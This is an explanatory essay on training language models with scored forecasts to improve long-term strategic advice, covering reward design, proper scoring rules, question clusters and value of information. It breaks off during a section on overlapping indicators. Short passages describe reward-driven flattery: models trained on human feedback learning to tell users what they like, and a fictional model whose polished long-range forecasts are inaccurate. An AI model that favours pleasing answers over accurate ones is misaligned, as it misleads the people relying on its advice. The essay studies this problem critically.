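# Turning strategic judgment into resolvable forecasts for training language models

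## Why long-term strategic judgment is hard to train

Strategic questions ask about long-term outcomes, bear on decisions people face now, and have answers that nobody can check soon. Examples include whether an export control will still work in ten years and which line of research will turn out to have mattered. People already ask large language models such questions, and several researchers want to train the models to answer them better. But training requires a grade for each answer, and these answers can't be graded for years, if ever. One proposal is to train models to forecast nearer events instead, scoring their probabilities against what happens and training on the scores. Whether this would improve strategic judgment depends on how much of the skill learned on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, which is still unknown.

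### Training by reward

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and sampling from those probabilities. Developers first pretrain the model to imitate an enormous body of human text, then train it with reinforcement learning. They give the model a task, sample several answers, and use a reward function to give each answer a numerical score. They then adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so training also strengthens sloppy reasoning that earns a high score by luck.

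Luck matters little in mathematics and programming, because a computer can compare an answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, within seconds. It matters more in strategic advice, which can't be checked so quickly. Suppose an official asks a model, in the autumn of 2026, whether to regulate advanced AI by placing duties on the few companies that run the strongest systems. The answer depends heavily on how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed models, which customers can reach only through a service the developer controls. If the gap is a few months, rules that bind only the closed developers will hold back a dangerous capability for only a few months. The official therefore needs to judge whether the best open-weight model will trail the best closed one by six months or less at the end of 2031.

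To reward the model for how its advice turned out, its developers would have to wait until 2032, when the model would be obsolete. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). The developers could train a successor on the result, but they would have only one result to train on, because the events of 2031 can't be rerun.

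That result would also depend on much besides the quality of the advice. If the official regulates and 2031 ends without a disaster, the advice may have been good, the leading open developer may have stopped publishing its models for commercial reasons, or the danger may never have been large. A fair grade would compare this outcome with what would have happened if the official had done the opposite, which nobody can observe.

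Noise alone would not prevent training. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* (2026), an essay from the blog Metal Ivy, points out that in pretraining, a model that predicts the next word well is sometimes penalized because the writer made a typo, but such accidents average out over many examples. But there are few strategic decisions to average over, and averaging does not remove a bias that runs through all the examples. If governments mostly ask for advice once a crisis has begun, bad results will follow even good advice.

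History contains many decisions whose long-term outcomes are now known, but a model pretrained on the internet has already been trained on those outcomes. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, raises the possibility of training a competent model without any information from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. The longer periods would require a lot of synthetic text, and the essay reports that even dating existing web pages reliably is harder than it sounds.

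### The grader's opinion as a substitute

Because the real result isn't available during training, developers usually reward answers based on someone's opinion of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. Advice about 2031 is therefore graded in 2026 on how it reads. The Metal Ivy essay describes the outcome as a model that learns to "give the answer the user will like".

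In *Recursive forecasting*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun imagines a model called Requiem in August 2032. It makes excellent forecasts one or two weeks ahead, and its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. When a user asks about an election three months away, Requiem's reasoning is more polished and compelling than the dry, hedged reasoning in its short-range forecasts. But within weeks events diverge from its forecast, even on intermediate developments that its short-range record suggests it could have predicted. This happens because its developers had based rewards on real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. For longer-range questions, they had used a reward model's immediate judgment.

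Arun made Requiem up, so the story isn't evidence that real models behave this way. But the mechanism needs few assumptions. When polish and accuracy diverge, and only polish earns reward on long-term questions, training pushes models toward polish on those questions. Arun's remedy, recursive forecasting, rewards each forecast by comparing it with the model's own later one. The problem matters most to people who hope to hand real decisions to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* lists good reasoning, even in domains where feedback is poor or absent, as one of the conditions for doing so.

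### Replacing the judgment with forecasts

A resolvable question has a fixed date and criteria by which anyone can determine the answer. "Will open models catch up?" is not resolvable. "Will the latest lag that Epoch AI has published by 31 March 2027 be six months or less?" is nearly resolvable, but someone still has to specify which of Epoch's figures counts. A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning the answer. If someone asks the Epoch question at the end of October 2026, the horizon is about five months. For the version about 2031, it is a little over five years.

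The proposal is to write questions that bear on the strategic one but resolve sooner, and to ask the model for a probability on each, giving it only information available on the forecast date. Once the questions resolve, developers score the probabilities and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning behind the forecasts that scored well. They can avoid the wait by using questions that have already resolved, provided they keep the answers from the model. They then ask the trained model the strategic question and hope for transfer, meaning improvement on questions unlike the ones it trained on.

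Advocates differ considerably in how much they expect skill at short-range forecasting to transfer to long-range forecasting. Forethought's 2024 essay describes AI systems writing questions about tomorrow's newspaper, other systems forecasting the answers, and still others resolving the questions the next day. This would produce enough data for a model to learn heuristics that nobody can put into words. Forecasts of one to twelve months would provide less data, so researchers would have to find out which styles of reasoning forecast well and teach those. Beyond a year, the essay assumes there is no ground truth and proposes human feedback instead, with the medium-range results used to work out what kind of feedback to give. Its only remark on direct transfer is that long-range forecasters may start as copies of short-range ones, insofar as the earlier training instils useful intuitions. The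 essay credits many of its ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman, who discussed how to make AI superhuman at forecasting in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

The Metal Ivy essay makes a much bolder claim. Its author trained an open model on forecasting questions and expects such training to produce "a better long term world model" and hence better advice on decisions large and small. The reward would be based on what the user would endorse in retrospect, after following the advice, rather than on what the user likes now. The evidence is a falling error on 100 questions from a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. A typical question was whether any AI model would reach 40% on a hard mathematics benchmark before May 2026. Such questions have a horizon of months, so the claim about a long-term world model is an extrapolation.

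Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) is more cautious. Forecasting has clear feedback because questions resolve. Scenario planning, which explores what would follow from different courses of action, has slower and noisier feedback, and nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Forethought suggests that the record on the parts that resolve could inform how far people trust the parts that don't. This could hold even if training on forecasts did not improve the model's strategic judgment. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* also uses forecasts as a check. It describes a "parliament" of AI advisors that would answer questions such as whether to deploy a new model, and suggests holding back all training data from after 2020 to test whether the advisors can forecast what came next and rediscover key results in major fields.

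Teams that build forecasting models tend to cite strategic uses as their motive but report results on nearer events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) cite high-stakes decisions under uncertainty but train on questions drawn from daily news. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) calls forecasting central to decisions in finance, policy and law. The training does improve forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) write that "time creates free supervision" and report that training cut a model's forecasting error by 27%. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) report 30–40% better calibration after training a model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Even on prediction-market questions, though, the training signal is rough.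 Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the outcomes "very noisy (and delayed)" in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

### Scoring a probability

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 can expect a loss of

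0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

One who reports 0.9 can expect

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the event's own unpredictability, which the forecaster can't reduce. The second is zero when the forecaster reports exactly p. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the score is the absolute difference and the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 gives only 0.30. A model trained on that score would learn to report probabilities of 0 or 1.

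Those are averages, and the score on a single question can be very misleading. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 scores better than one who honestly says 0.7 whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. The honest forecaster comes out ahead only over many questions, and in this example it takes about 85 independent ones for the expected difference in score to reach twice its standard error. That is feasible for a developer with thousands of resolved questions, but not for one with a single strategic outcome per decade, even if nothing confounds that outcome.

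Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, and it is an incomplete measure of skill. If half the questions in a set resolve yes, a forecaster who says 50% to all of them has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25, but no ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore say that forecasts should be as sharp (as close to 0% or 100%) as calibration allows. Because calibration applies to a particular batch, good calibration on three-month questions doesn't establish good calibration on five-year questions.

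### How far open models trail today

A forecast about 2031 has to start from the current gap between open-weight and closed models. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day up to 28 May, they took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch estimate put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

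Epoch's four-month estimate is below the six-month threshold, but much of that margin comes from its counting rule. Epoch treats an open model as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months, which equals the threshold. They also warn that their figure may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best systems. *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public with private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's figure, the true lag would exceed six months.

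The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on the subject matter. In October 2026, Epoch's page on *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6–7 months. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Epoch's general index has shown a gap of roughly 3–7 months since DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. It criticizes such indices for testing models in simple standard set-ups, without the software that the models learned to work with. Two careful forecasters could agree on every fact about 2031 and still resolve the question differently, unless the question specifies the index and the rule for resolving it.

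### Probabilities, causes and choices

The official in the example needs to estimate how likely a narrow gap is, understand what keeps it narrow, and choose a policy. Forecast training directly rewards estimating probabilities. A model could score well on quarterly versions of the open-weight question by noting that the lag has stayed between three and seven months and assuming it will stay there, without understanding why.

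Understanding causes starts to matter when the pattern breaks, for example because a large open developer stops publishing or a law forbids it. Such breaks are rare within three months, so short-term questions only weakly reward understanding causes. Over five years, a break may decide the answer. Metal Ivy describes a version of this problem. Training on the prices of busy prediction markets brought quick gains on those questions but generalised poorly to others. Metal Ivy's tentative explanation is that good forecasts for heavily discussed questions are available online, and the model learned to find them instead of reasoning.

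Choosing between actions is even further from what the score measures. Xu and colleagues note that M6, a forecasting competition, highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions. Betting is the easy case, since the bettor can use the market price to work out what a given probability is worth, and a small bet doesn't affect the event. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues estimated a return of over 10% for their model in a simulation of Polymarket trading. Unlike a small bet, the official's decision may itself change the gap. Choosing well requires a forecast for each option and a view on which results are worth having.

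A forecast can even get a perfect score while causing harm. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules over the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that it can't risk falling behind, and speeds up, so the forecast proves accurate largely because the companies read it.

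## Breaking a strategic question into forecasts that can be scored

Someone has to write nearer-term questions before a model can train on them. The usual method comes from people who advise governments, who designed it for human forecasters.

### Question clusters

Scenario planners imagine several futures in detail without saying how likely each one is. Forecasters give probabilities, but only on narrow questions. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, tried to combine the two approaches. Tetlock co-founded the team that won a forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency.

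Their main example uses four scenarios that the RAND Corporation wrote for China's place in the world in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. A government can't prepare fully for all four, so it needs to know which is most likely. But nobody can score the forecast "China will be triumphant", because nobody has defined "triumphant" precisely enough. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by 31 December, but a government can learn little from that estimate about the next thirty years.

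Scoblic and Tetlock propose a question cluster, a set of short-term questions whose answers would give early evidence about which scenario is emerging. For the triumphant scenario they suggest three:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's international television network overtake Voice of America among African audiences?

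Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

They want the questions in a cluster to differ, so that no single event has too much influence. They also want questions whose answers could count against the scenario, because people who have imagined a future in detail tend to see signs of it everywhere. However, they don't explain how much each answer should change the long-term forecast. Growth above 10% was very unlikely when they wrote, so policymakers would have learned very little from the expected answer, no.

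### From drivers to questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting site, follows a more explicit procedure that the company Cultivate Labs developed. As RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes it, analysts work downwards from the strategic question:

1. They write down the strategic question.
2. They list its drivers, the factors that directly influence the answer.
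3. They divide any driver that is too broad into sub-drivers.
4. For each driver or sub-driver they look for signals, meaning specific measurements or events that indicate which way it is moving.
5. They turn the signals into forecasting questions, each with a date, a source and criteria for the answer.

Once the forecasts have been made, the analysts use them to address the strategic question, a step the Initiative calls recomposition. The result may be a dashboard, a report or an index.

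For the official's question, whether open-weight models will trail closed ones by six months or less at the end of 2031, one possible breakdown looks like this:

| Driver | Sub-driver | Signal | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to publish weights | Commercial strategy | Distance between a developer's best open model and its best model of any kind | Will the leading open developers still publish models close to their best at the end of 2027? |
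| Ability to train strong models | Access to computing power | Training compute of the largest open models | On 31 March 2028, will Epoch AI's database list an open model from 2027 with at least half the training compute of that year's largest closed model? |
| Spread of methods from closed developers | Imitation of released models | Time that open models take to match a new closed model | By 30 June 2027, will an open model match the score that the best closed model had on Epoch's index on 31 December 2026? |
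| Law | Bans on publishing weights | National laws in force | On 31 December 2027, will a US or Chinese law forbid companies to publish the weights of models above some level of capability or compute? |

The question about willingness to publish still needs work. A careless first draft might read: "Will China's top labs stay committed to open source next year?" It leaves open which labs are at the top and what counts as commitment. A lab could also publish a small model every month while selling access to a much stronger one, and a generous reader would still call it committed. A repaired version would be:

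> This question covers the three developers whose open-weight models score highest on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index on 31 October 2026. By 31 December 2027, will each of them have published the weights of a model that scores no more than five points below the best model it had released in any form by 30 September 2027? The comparison uses the index as it stands on 31 January 2028. Weights count as published if anyone can download them from the developer, whatever the licence. If Epoch has stopped publishing the index, the question is void.

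The three months between September and December allow for developers that sell a model first and publish its weights later. The five-point margin keeps the answer from depending on a paid version that is only slightly better. This margin is smaller than the average 8-point gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026, so a developer that held back a much stronger model would fail the test.

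The repaired question can still give a misleading answer. If one of the three developers stopped releasing models, its old open model would remain its best, and the question could resolve yes even though the open developers had lost a competitor. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had their question writers look for such cases before settling on a wording. The simplest remedy is probably a companion question about whether each developer has released any new weights during 2027, because another clause would make an already long question longer.

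### Putting the answers back together

Foretell, the forecasting project that the RAND Forecasting Initiative grew out of, also had to combine its answers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, launched Foretell in 2020. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts with three scenarios for 2025, which differ in whether US-China tensions rise and whether the AI industry booms. It breaks each scenario into "predictors", roughly what RAND calls drivers, and chooses measurable quantities for each predictor. For rising tensions, it uses trade, visas for highly skilled Chinese workers, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

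For each quantity, they projected past values forward and asked a crowd, mostly graduate students, to forecast the same period. They calculated a "trend departure", the difference between the crowd's forecast and the projection, divided by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. The crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156, or about 0.9. The other three measures of tension had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average of the four gave the predictor an overall departure of 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and the airspace incursions a tenth raised it to 0.8.

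Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into a score for each scenario. They thought that with so few predictors, the choice of predictors and weights would add error without adding insight. Their results support this. By far the largest departure, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which the crowd expected to grow much faster than their past trend. Growth in remote work was a predictor of the scenario in which tensions fall and the AI industry booms, so adding up the departures with equal weights would have put that scenario well ahead of the other two. Page and colleagues instead saw a close contest between the two scenarios in which tensions rise, because the crowd expected worse US–China relations and more military spending on AI research.

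That reading may well have been right, but it depended on their judgment of which predictors mattered. A trend departure measures how surprising a forecast is compared with past data, not how much the forecast should change anyone's view of the scenario.

In an early check of 16 resolved questions, CSET found signs that the crowd was good at the narrower task of predicting when a quantity would depart from its historical trend. But some of the questions had stayed open during the period they covered, and CSET acknowledged that forecasters may have used data from that period. Even a perfect record on such questions would not show which of them to ask.

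### Choosing questions by value of information

An indicator is a nearer event or measurement whose outcome should change the long-term forecast. Value of information measures how much someone can expect to gain from learning that outcome. McCaslin and colleagues write U for the long-term outcome and c for the indicator. They ask each forecaster for P(U), the current probability of U, for P(c), and for P(U|c), the probability of U if c happens. The probability of U if c does not happen follows from these:

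P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)].

They then measure how far each possible answer would move the forecast, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Value of information is the average divergence over the two possible answers:

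VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c)‖P(U)).

This equals the forecaster's expected gain in logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, from learning the indicator's outcome before forecasting U.

Learning the answer to U itself would give the maximum VOI, which equals the entropy of the current forecast, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The entropy is highest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the forecaster becomes certain. McCaslin and colleagues divide an indicator's VOI by this maximum and call the result the percentage of maximum, or POM VOI. Without this division, a forecaster who gives U one chance in a million would appear to learn almost nothing from any indicator, because so little uncertainty remains.

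The same idea works with the Brier score, and the arithmetic is easier. Suppose the official puts the chance of a narrow gap in 2031 at P(U) = 0.40. Let C be a yes to the repaired question about publishing, with P(C) = 0.60. If the developers keep publishing models close to their best, the official would raise the forecast to P(U|C) = 0.55. If they don't, the official would lower it to P(U|not C) = 0.175. The numbers are made up but consistent, since 0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.175 = 0.40.

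Without knowing C, the official forecasts 0.40 and expects a Brier score of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. After learning C, the expected score is

0.60 × (0.55 × 0.45) + 0.40 × (0.175 × 0.825) = 0.1485 + 0.0578 = 0.2063 (before rounding, 0.20625).

The indicator's expected improvement to the Brier score is 0.0338. This is 14% of the 0.24 improvement from knowing U itself, which would bring the score to zero. The whole improvement comes from the possibility of a no. A yes would leave the official better informed but slightly less certain, because it would move the forecast from 0.40 to 0.55, closer to even odds, and raise the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.2475.

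Now consider a legal ban on publishing weights. Suppose the official gives it a 3% chance, P(D) = 0.03, and would lower the forecast to P(U|D) = 0.10 if it happened. That is a drop of 30 points, much larger than either movement in the previous example. But without a ban the forecast would rise only to about 0.409, and that is the result to expect 97% of the time. The expected improvement is

0.03 × (0.10 − 0.40)² + 0.97 × (0.409 − 0.40)² ≈ 0.0028,

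or about 1.2% of the maximum. (This calculation uses a shortcut: the expected improvement in Brier score always equals the average squared change in the forecast.) The ban may still deserve close monitoring, since the official would have to react quickly if one passed. As a source of information about 2031, though, the question about publishing is worth about twelve times as much.

FRI's logarithmic measure gives similar figures here, 11% for publishing and 1.0% for the ban. The two measures diverge when U is very unlikely. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.25%, and an event with a 1% chance would multiply that chance by 13.4 if it happened. The event would score about 3.3% of the maximum on the logarithmic measure but 0.4% on the Brier version, because changes among very small probabilities barely affect squared error. Anyone ranking questions about rare disasters therefore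 has to decide first which kind of improvement matters.

The ranking is also very sensitive to conditional forecasts that nobody can check for years. If the official would raise the forecast to 0.45 after a yes, instead of 0.55, the forecast after a no must be 0.325 to stay consistent. The publishing question then captures 1.6% of the maximum, barely more than the ban does, instead of 14%. The procedure therefore still depends on strategic judgment to estimate how each indicator bears on the outcome.

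The values of several indicators also don't simply add up. If developers stop publishing because they have run out of computing power, a question about compute and a question about publishing will provide some of the same information. McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of their best questions to see how much independent information the questions provided. A developer assembling a cluster of questions should likewise value a second question by what it adds once the answer to the first is known.

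### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviewing experts would produce more informative questions than those already on forecasting sites. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or its risks and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions. The long-term outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, which they defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

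Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would make extinction much more likely. The interviewee chose the best of these, imagined that it had happened, and looked for a further event by a later date. This chain is a conditional tree, a simplified diagram of how each event would change the probability of what follows. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. A separate team then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, because experts rarely have practice in writing the criteria for resolving them.

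Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used those estimates, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Finally, the researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

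Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The interview questions were nine times as informative as the popular ones, but the popular ones provided very little information. Two of the popular questions, about films made by AI and language models playing chess, scored 0.00% of the maximum. The interview questions resolving by 2030 averaged a little over 1%. The highest-scoring one, on whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their money, elections, housing or jobs, scored 3.55%. By these forecasters' own estimates, then, knowing the answer to a typical interview question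 would barely reduce their uncertainty about extinction.

The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of them had passed a screening for informativeness in which the same eight superforecasters took part, while the researchers chose the other questions for popularity. This advantage may have been modest, since the screening only weakly predicted the final scores and two questions were picked at random from the bottom half. The average also depends heavily on the question about people losing access to money and elections, which accounted for about two-fifths of the 2030 total. McCaslin and colleagues note that its rank was partly due to one forecaster's strong opinion.

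Different people would also have picked different questions. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a separate group of 11 experts put it at 17%. For the experts, the most informative question was whether there would still be no aligned AGI (a broadly capable AI that reliably does what people intend) by 2070. Its informativeness was 14.7% of the maximum for them but only 0.4% for the superforecasters. However, four to six experts answered each question, and the superforecasters were both better forecasters and less worried, so the study doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

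A small change in subject can even reverse the direction of an update. When the experts considered AI shutting people out of money and elections, they raised their estimates of extinction. A reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting and so lower the risk. In reply, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in another of its studies, a largely overlapping group had lowered its estimates when the warnings involved mass deaths or great damage. The difference may come from the type of warning or from the small samples. (Whether such an event would change the risk, or only reveal it, is a separate question about causes.)

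The study's most important limitation is that it measured informativeness by how much forecasters expected to change their minds, not by whether those changes would be right. Many forecasters struggled to keep their answers consistent, at first giving figures that implied an indicator and extinction together were more likely than extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying the participants again when the 2030 questions resolve. That would show whether they update as they expected to, but not whether those updates are right, because the outcome is extinction by 2100. Anyone can forecast the same outcome in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which pairs it with four of the study's indicators. A better test would apply the method to outcomes that resolve within a few years, as the researchers also suggest.

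The method also takes a lot of work, requiring 24 interviews and then a team to write 75 questions. The experts gladly spent an hour thinking up questions but were much less willing to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend turning only one or two ideas from each interview into finished questions.

### Easy questions and important ones

A question that is easy to resolve may hardly be worth asking. Warren Hatch, who runs the forecasting company Good Judgment, calls this the "rigor-relevance trade-off" in the magazine Luckbox. A business might want to know what market conditions will be like after the pandemic, but nobody can score an answer to that question. A forecast of the average US tariff on Chinese imports on 31 January 2022 can be scored, but few businesses make plans around that number alone.

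Forecasting tournaments have tended to favour rigour. IARPA's tournament collected about 400,000 forecasts on 500 questions, according to *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight* (Scoblic, 2021). *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy proposal from FAS, argues that the organisers made those questions easy to write and resolve at the expense of policy relevance. Developers of forecasting models have an even stronger reason to favour such questions, because they need thousands that a computer can resolve without dispute. A model trained on the questions that are easiest to resolve could become very good at forecasting prices and published statistics while getting little practice at what the official needs.

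Even careful writers can produce a question that no longer measures what it was meant to measure. One of FRI's experts suggested watching for AI systems that help to develop other AI systems. The finished question would resolve yes if any two of three things happened by 2026: three review articles written entirely by AI appeared in reasonably prominent journals, three apps written entirely by AI were in commercial use, and more than 70% of leading mechanical engineers surveyed said they could not do their current research without AI. Each criterion can be checked, but none is about AI development, so a model could forecast all three perfectly and still be unable to predict what the expert suggested watching for.

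Even so, some simple questions are informative. FRI asked whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, would double every two years until 2030. Resolving this question takes little more than a series of revenue figures, and the superforecasters ranked it third of the 23 questions in the final comparison, at 1.68% of the maximum. A more complicated question, about companies letting AI handle their purchasing, scored 0.02%. Estimating the value of each candidate question seems better than assuming that important questions must be hard to score.

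The people who will use the forecasts can help keep the questions relevant. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes a second Foretell trial, on the future relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. CSET interviewed people involved in the debate and broke the question into parts that forecasters could answer, about the state of the relationship and the factors that affect it. It then collected forecasts from those people and from the crowd to find out where they disagreed or were unsure. In the open-weight example, an official and an adviser might agree about chips but disagree about whether developers will keep publishing. The repaired question would then be more useful to them than another one about chips.

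### Can language models write the questions?

Training needs far more questions than interviews can supply, so developers would like models to write them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to generate or filter candidate questions. Generating questions in bulk from news articles is already common, but writing a question about a reported event is easier than finding events that bear on what happens in 2031.

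The most direct evidence on strategic questions is discouraging, though thin. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, reviewed questions about Russia's war in Ukraine that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok had drafted from a detailed prompt. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto in the Security Council. Such a question may be clear and still have almost no value of information, because everyone already expects the answer to be no.

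The other models mostly failed on resolution. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty counts and locations that nobody has, and its attempts to name sources introduced contradictions. Claude set a 50% threshold for changes in sanctions without specifying how to measure sanctions. Some of Grok's questions could resolve only long after the fighting had ended, too late to inform policy during the war.

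Adler leads Good Judgment's question team and discloses that he has a stake in the result. He gives no scores and no blind comparison of the models' drafts with human ones. The models date from late 2025 and have since been replaced. His examples show which mistakes to check for, but not how often current models make them.

Newer systems do much more checking. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a 13-stage process that turns research papers into forecasting questions. Language models draft the questions, remove duplicates and criticise one another's work, and filters select for quality and priority. These checks could plausibly catch a missing source or an undefined threshold, since finding a fault in a draft is usually easier than writing a good question. However, the priority filter selects for importance, tractability, neglect and urgency, and a question could do well on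 all four even if its answer would give the official no information about the gap in 2031.

Choosing informative questions on someone else's behalf is hard even for people. In the FRI study, five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well tried to pick the questions those experts would find most informative, but their picks correlated only weakly with the experts' own ratings. A model choosing questions for an official would face the same difficulty, and it would also have to estimate the conditional forecasts that value of information depends on. Developers could fairly cheaply test how well a model does by mixing its questions with questions from expert interviews and asking the same forecasters to rate them all without knowing which are which.

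## Linking indicators and decisions to the long-term outcome

Once a model has forecast the nearer questions, someone has to turn the results back into a forecast for 2031. If U is the long-term outcome and C the indicator, the rule is

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C).

In the open-weight example, U is a gap of six months or less at the end of 2031. C is a yes to the question about whether the leading open developers will still publish models close to their best. The official began with P(C) = 0.60, P(U|C) = 0.55 and P(U|not C) = 0.175, which together give P(U) = 0.40. Suppose a well-trained model now puts P(C) at 0.80. If the official accepts this and leaves the two conditional forecasts alone, the new estimate is

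0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.175 = 0.44 + 0.035 = 0.475.

The same arithmetic can change a forecast before any news arrives. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes an expert who puts the probability of U at 10% without much thought. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event and the probability of U with and without it, and these three estimates imply 13% for U. Molly considers the discrepancy useful because it shows that thinking about the related event changed the expert's mind. The 13% figure is not necessarily more accurate than the original 10%.

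### The links stay unscored

Training on questions that resolve by 2027 can directly improve the forecast of 0.80, but not the 0.55 or the 0.175, which are forecasts about 2031. Suppose an adviser also starts from P(C) = 0.60 and P(U) = 0.40 but believes that publishing matters less, with P(U|C) = 0.45 and P(U|not C) = 0.325. The model's forecast of 0.80 raises the adviser's P(U) only to 0.425. If the developers do keep publishing, the official's P(U) will be 0.55 and the adviser's 0.45, although their records on the near-term question are identical. The single yes-or-no result in 2031 will then test only P(U|C).

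Developers could give a model practice at judging such links by using pairs of resolved questions. Metaculus publishes "conditional pairs", in which forecasters predict a child question for each possible answer to a parent question. In one pair, the parent question is whether Bing has at least 5% of the search market in March 2024, and the child question is about a fall in Alphabet's market value. Two people can agree on how likely each event is and still disagree about how the events are related, and their forecasts on the pair would show that disagreement. But the links in resolved pairs mostly span months or a few years, so using them for 2031 again relies on the skill transferring to longer periods.

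### Indicators that overlap

When there are several indicators, updating the forecast on each one separately can mislead. These updates are usually made by multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p). A yes to C raises the official's forecast from 0.40 to 0.55, which multiplies the odds by 1.83. If another question about the same developers has the same probabilities and both resolve yes, multiplying the odds by 1.83 twice gives a forecast of 69%.

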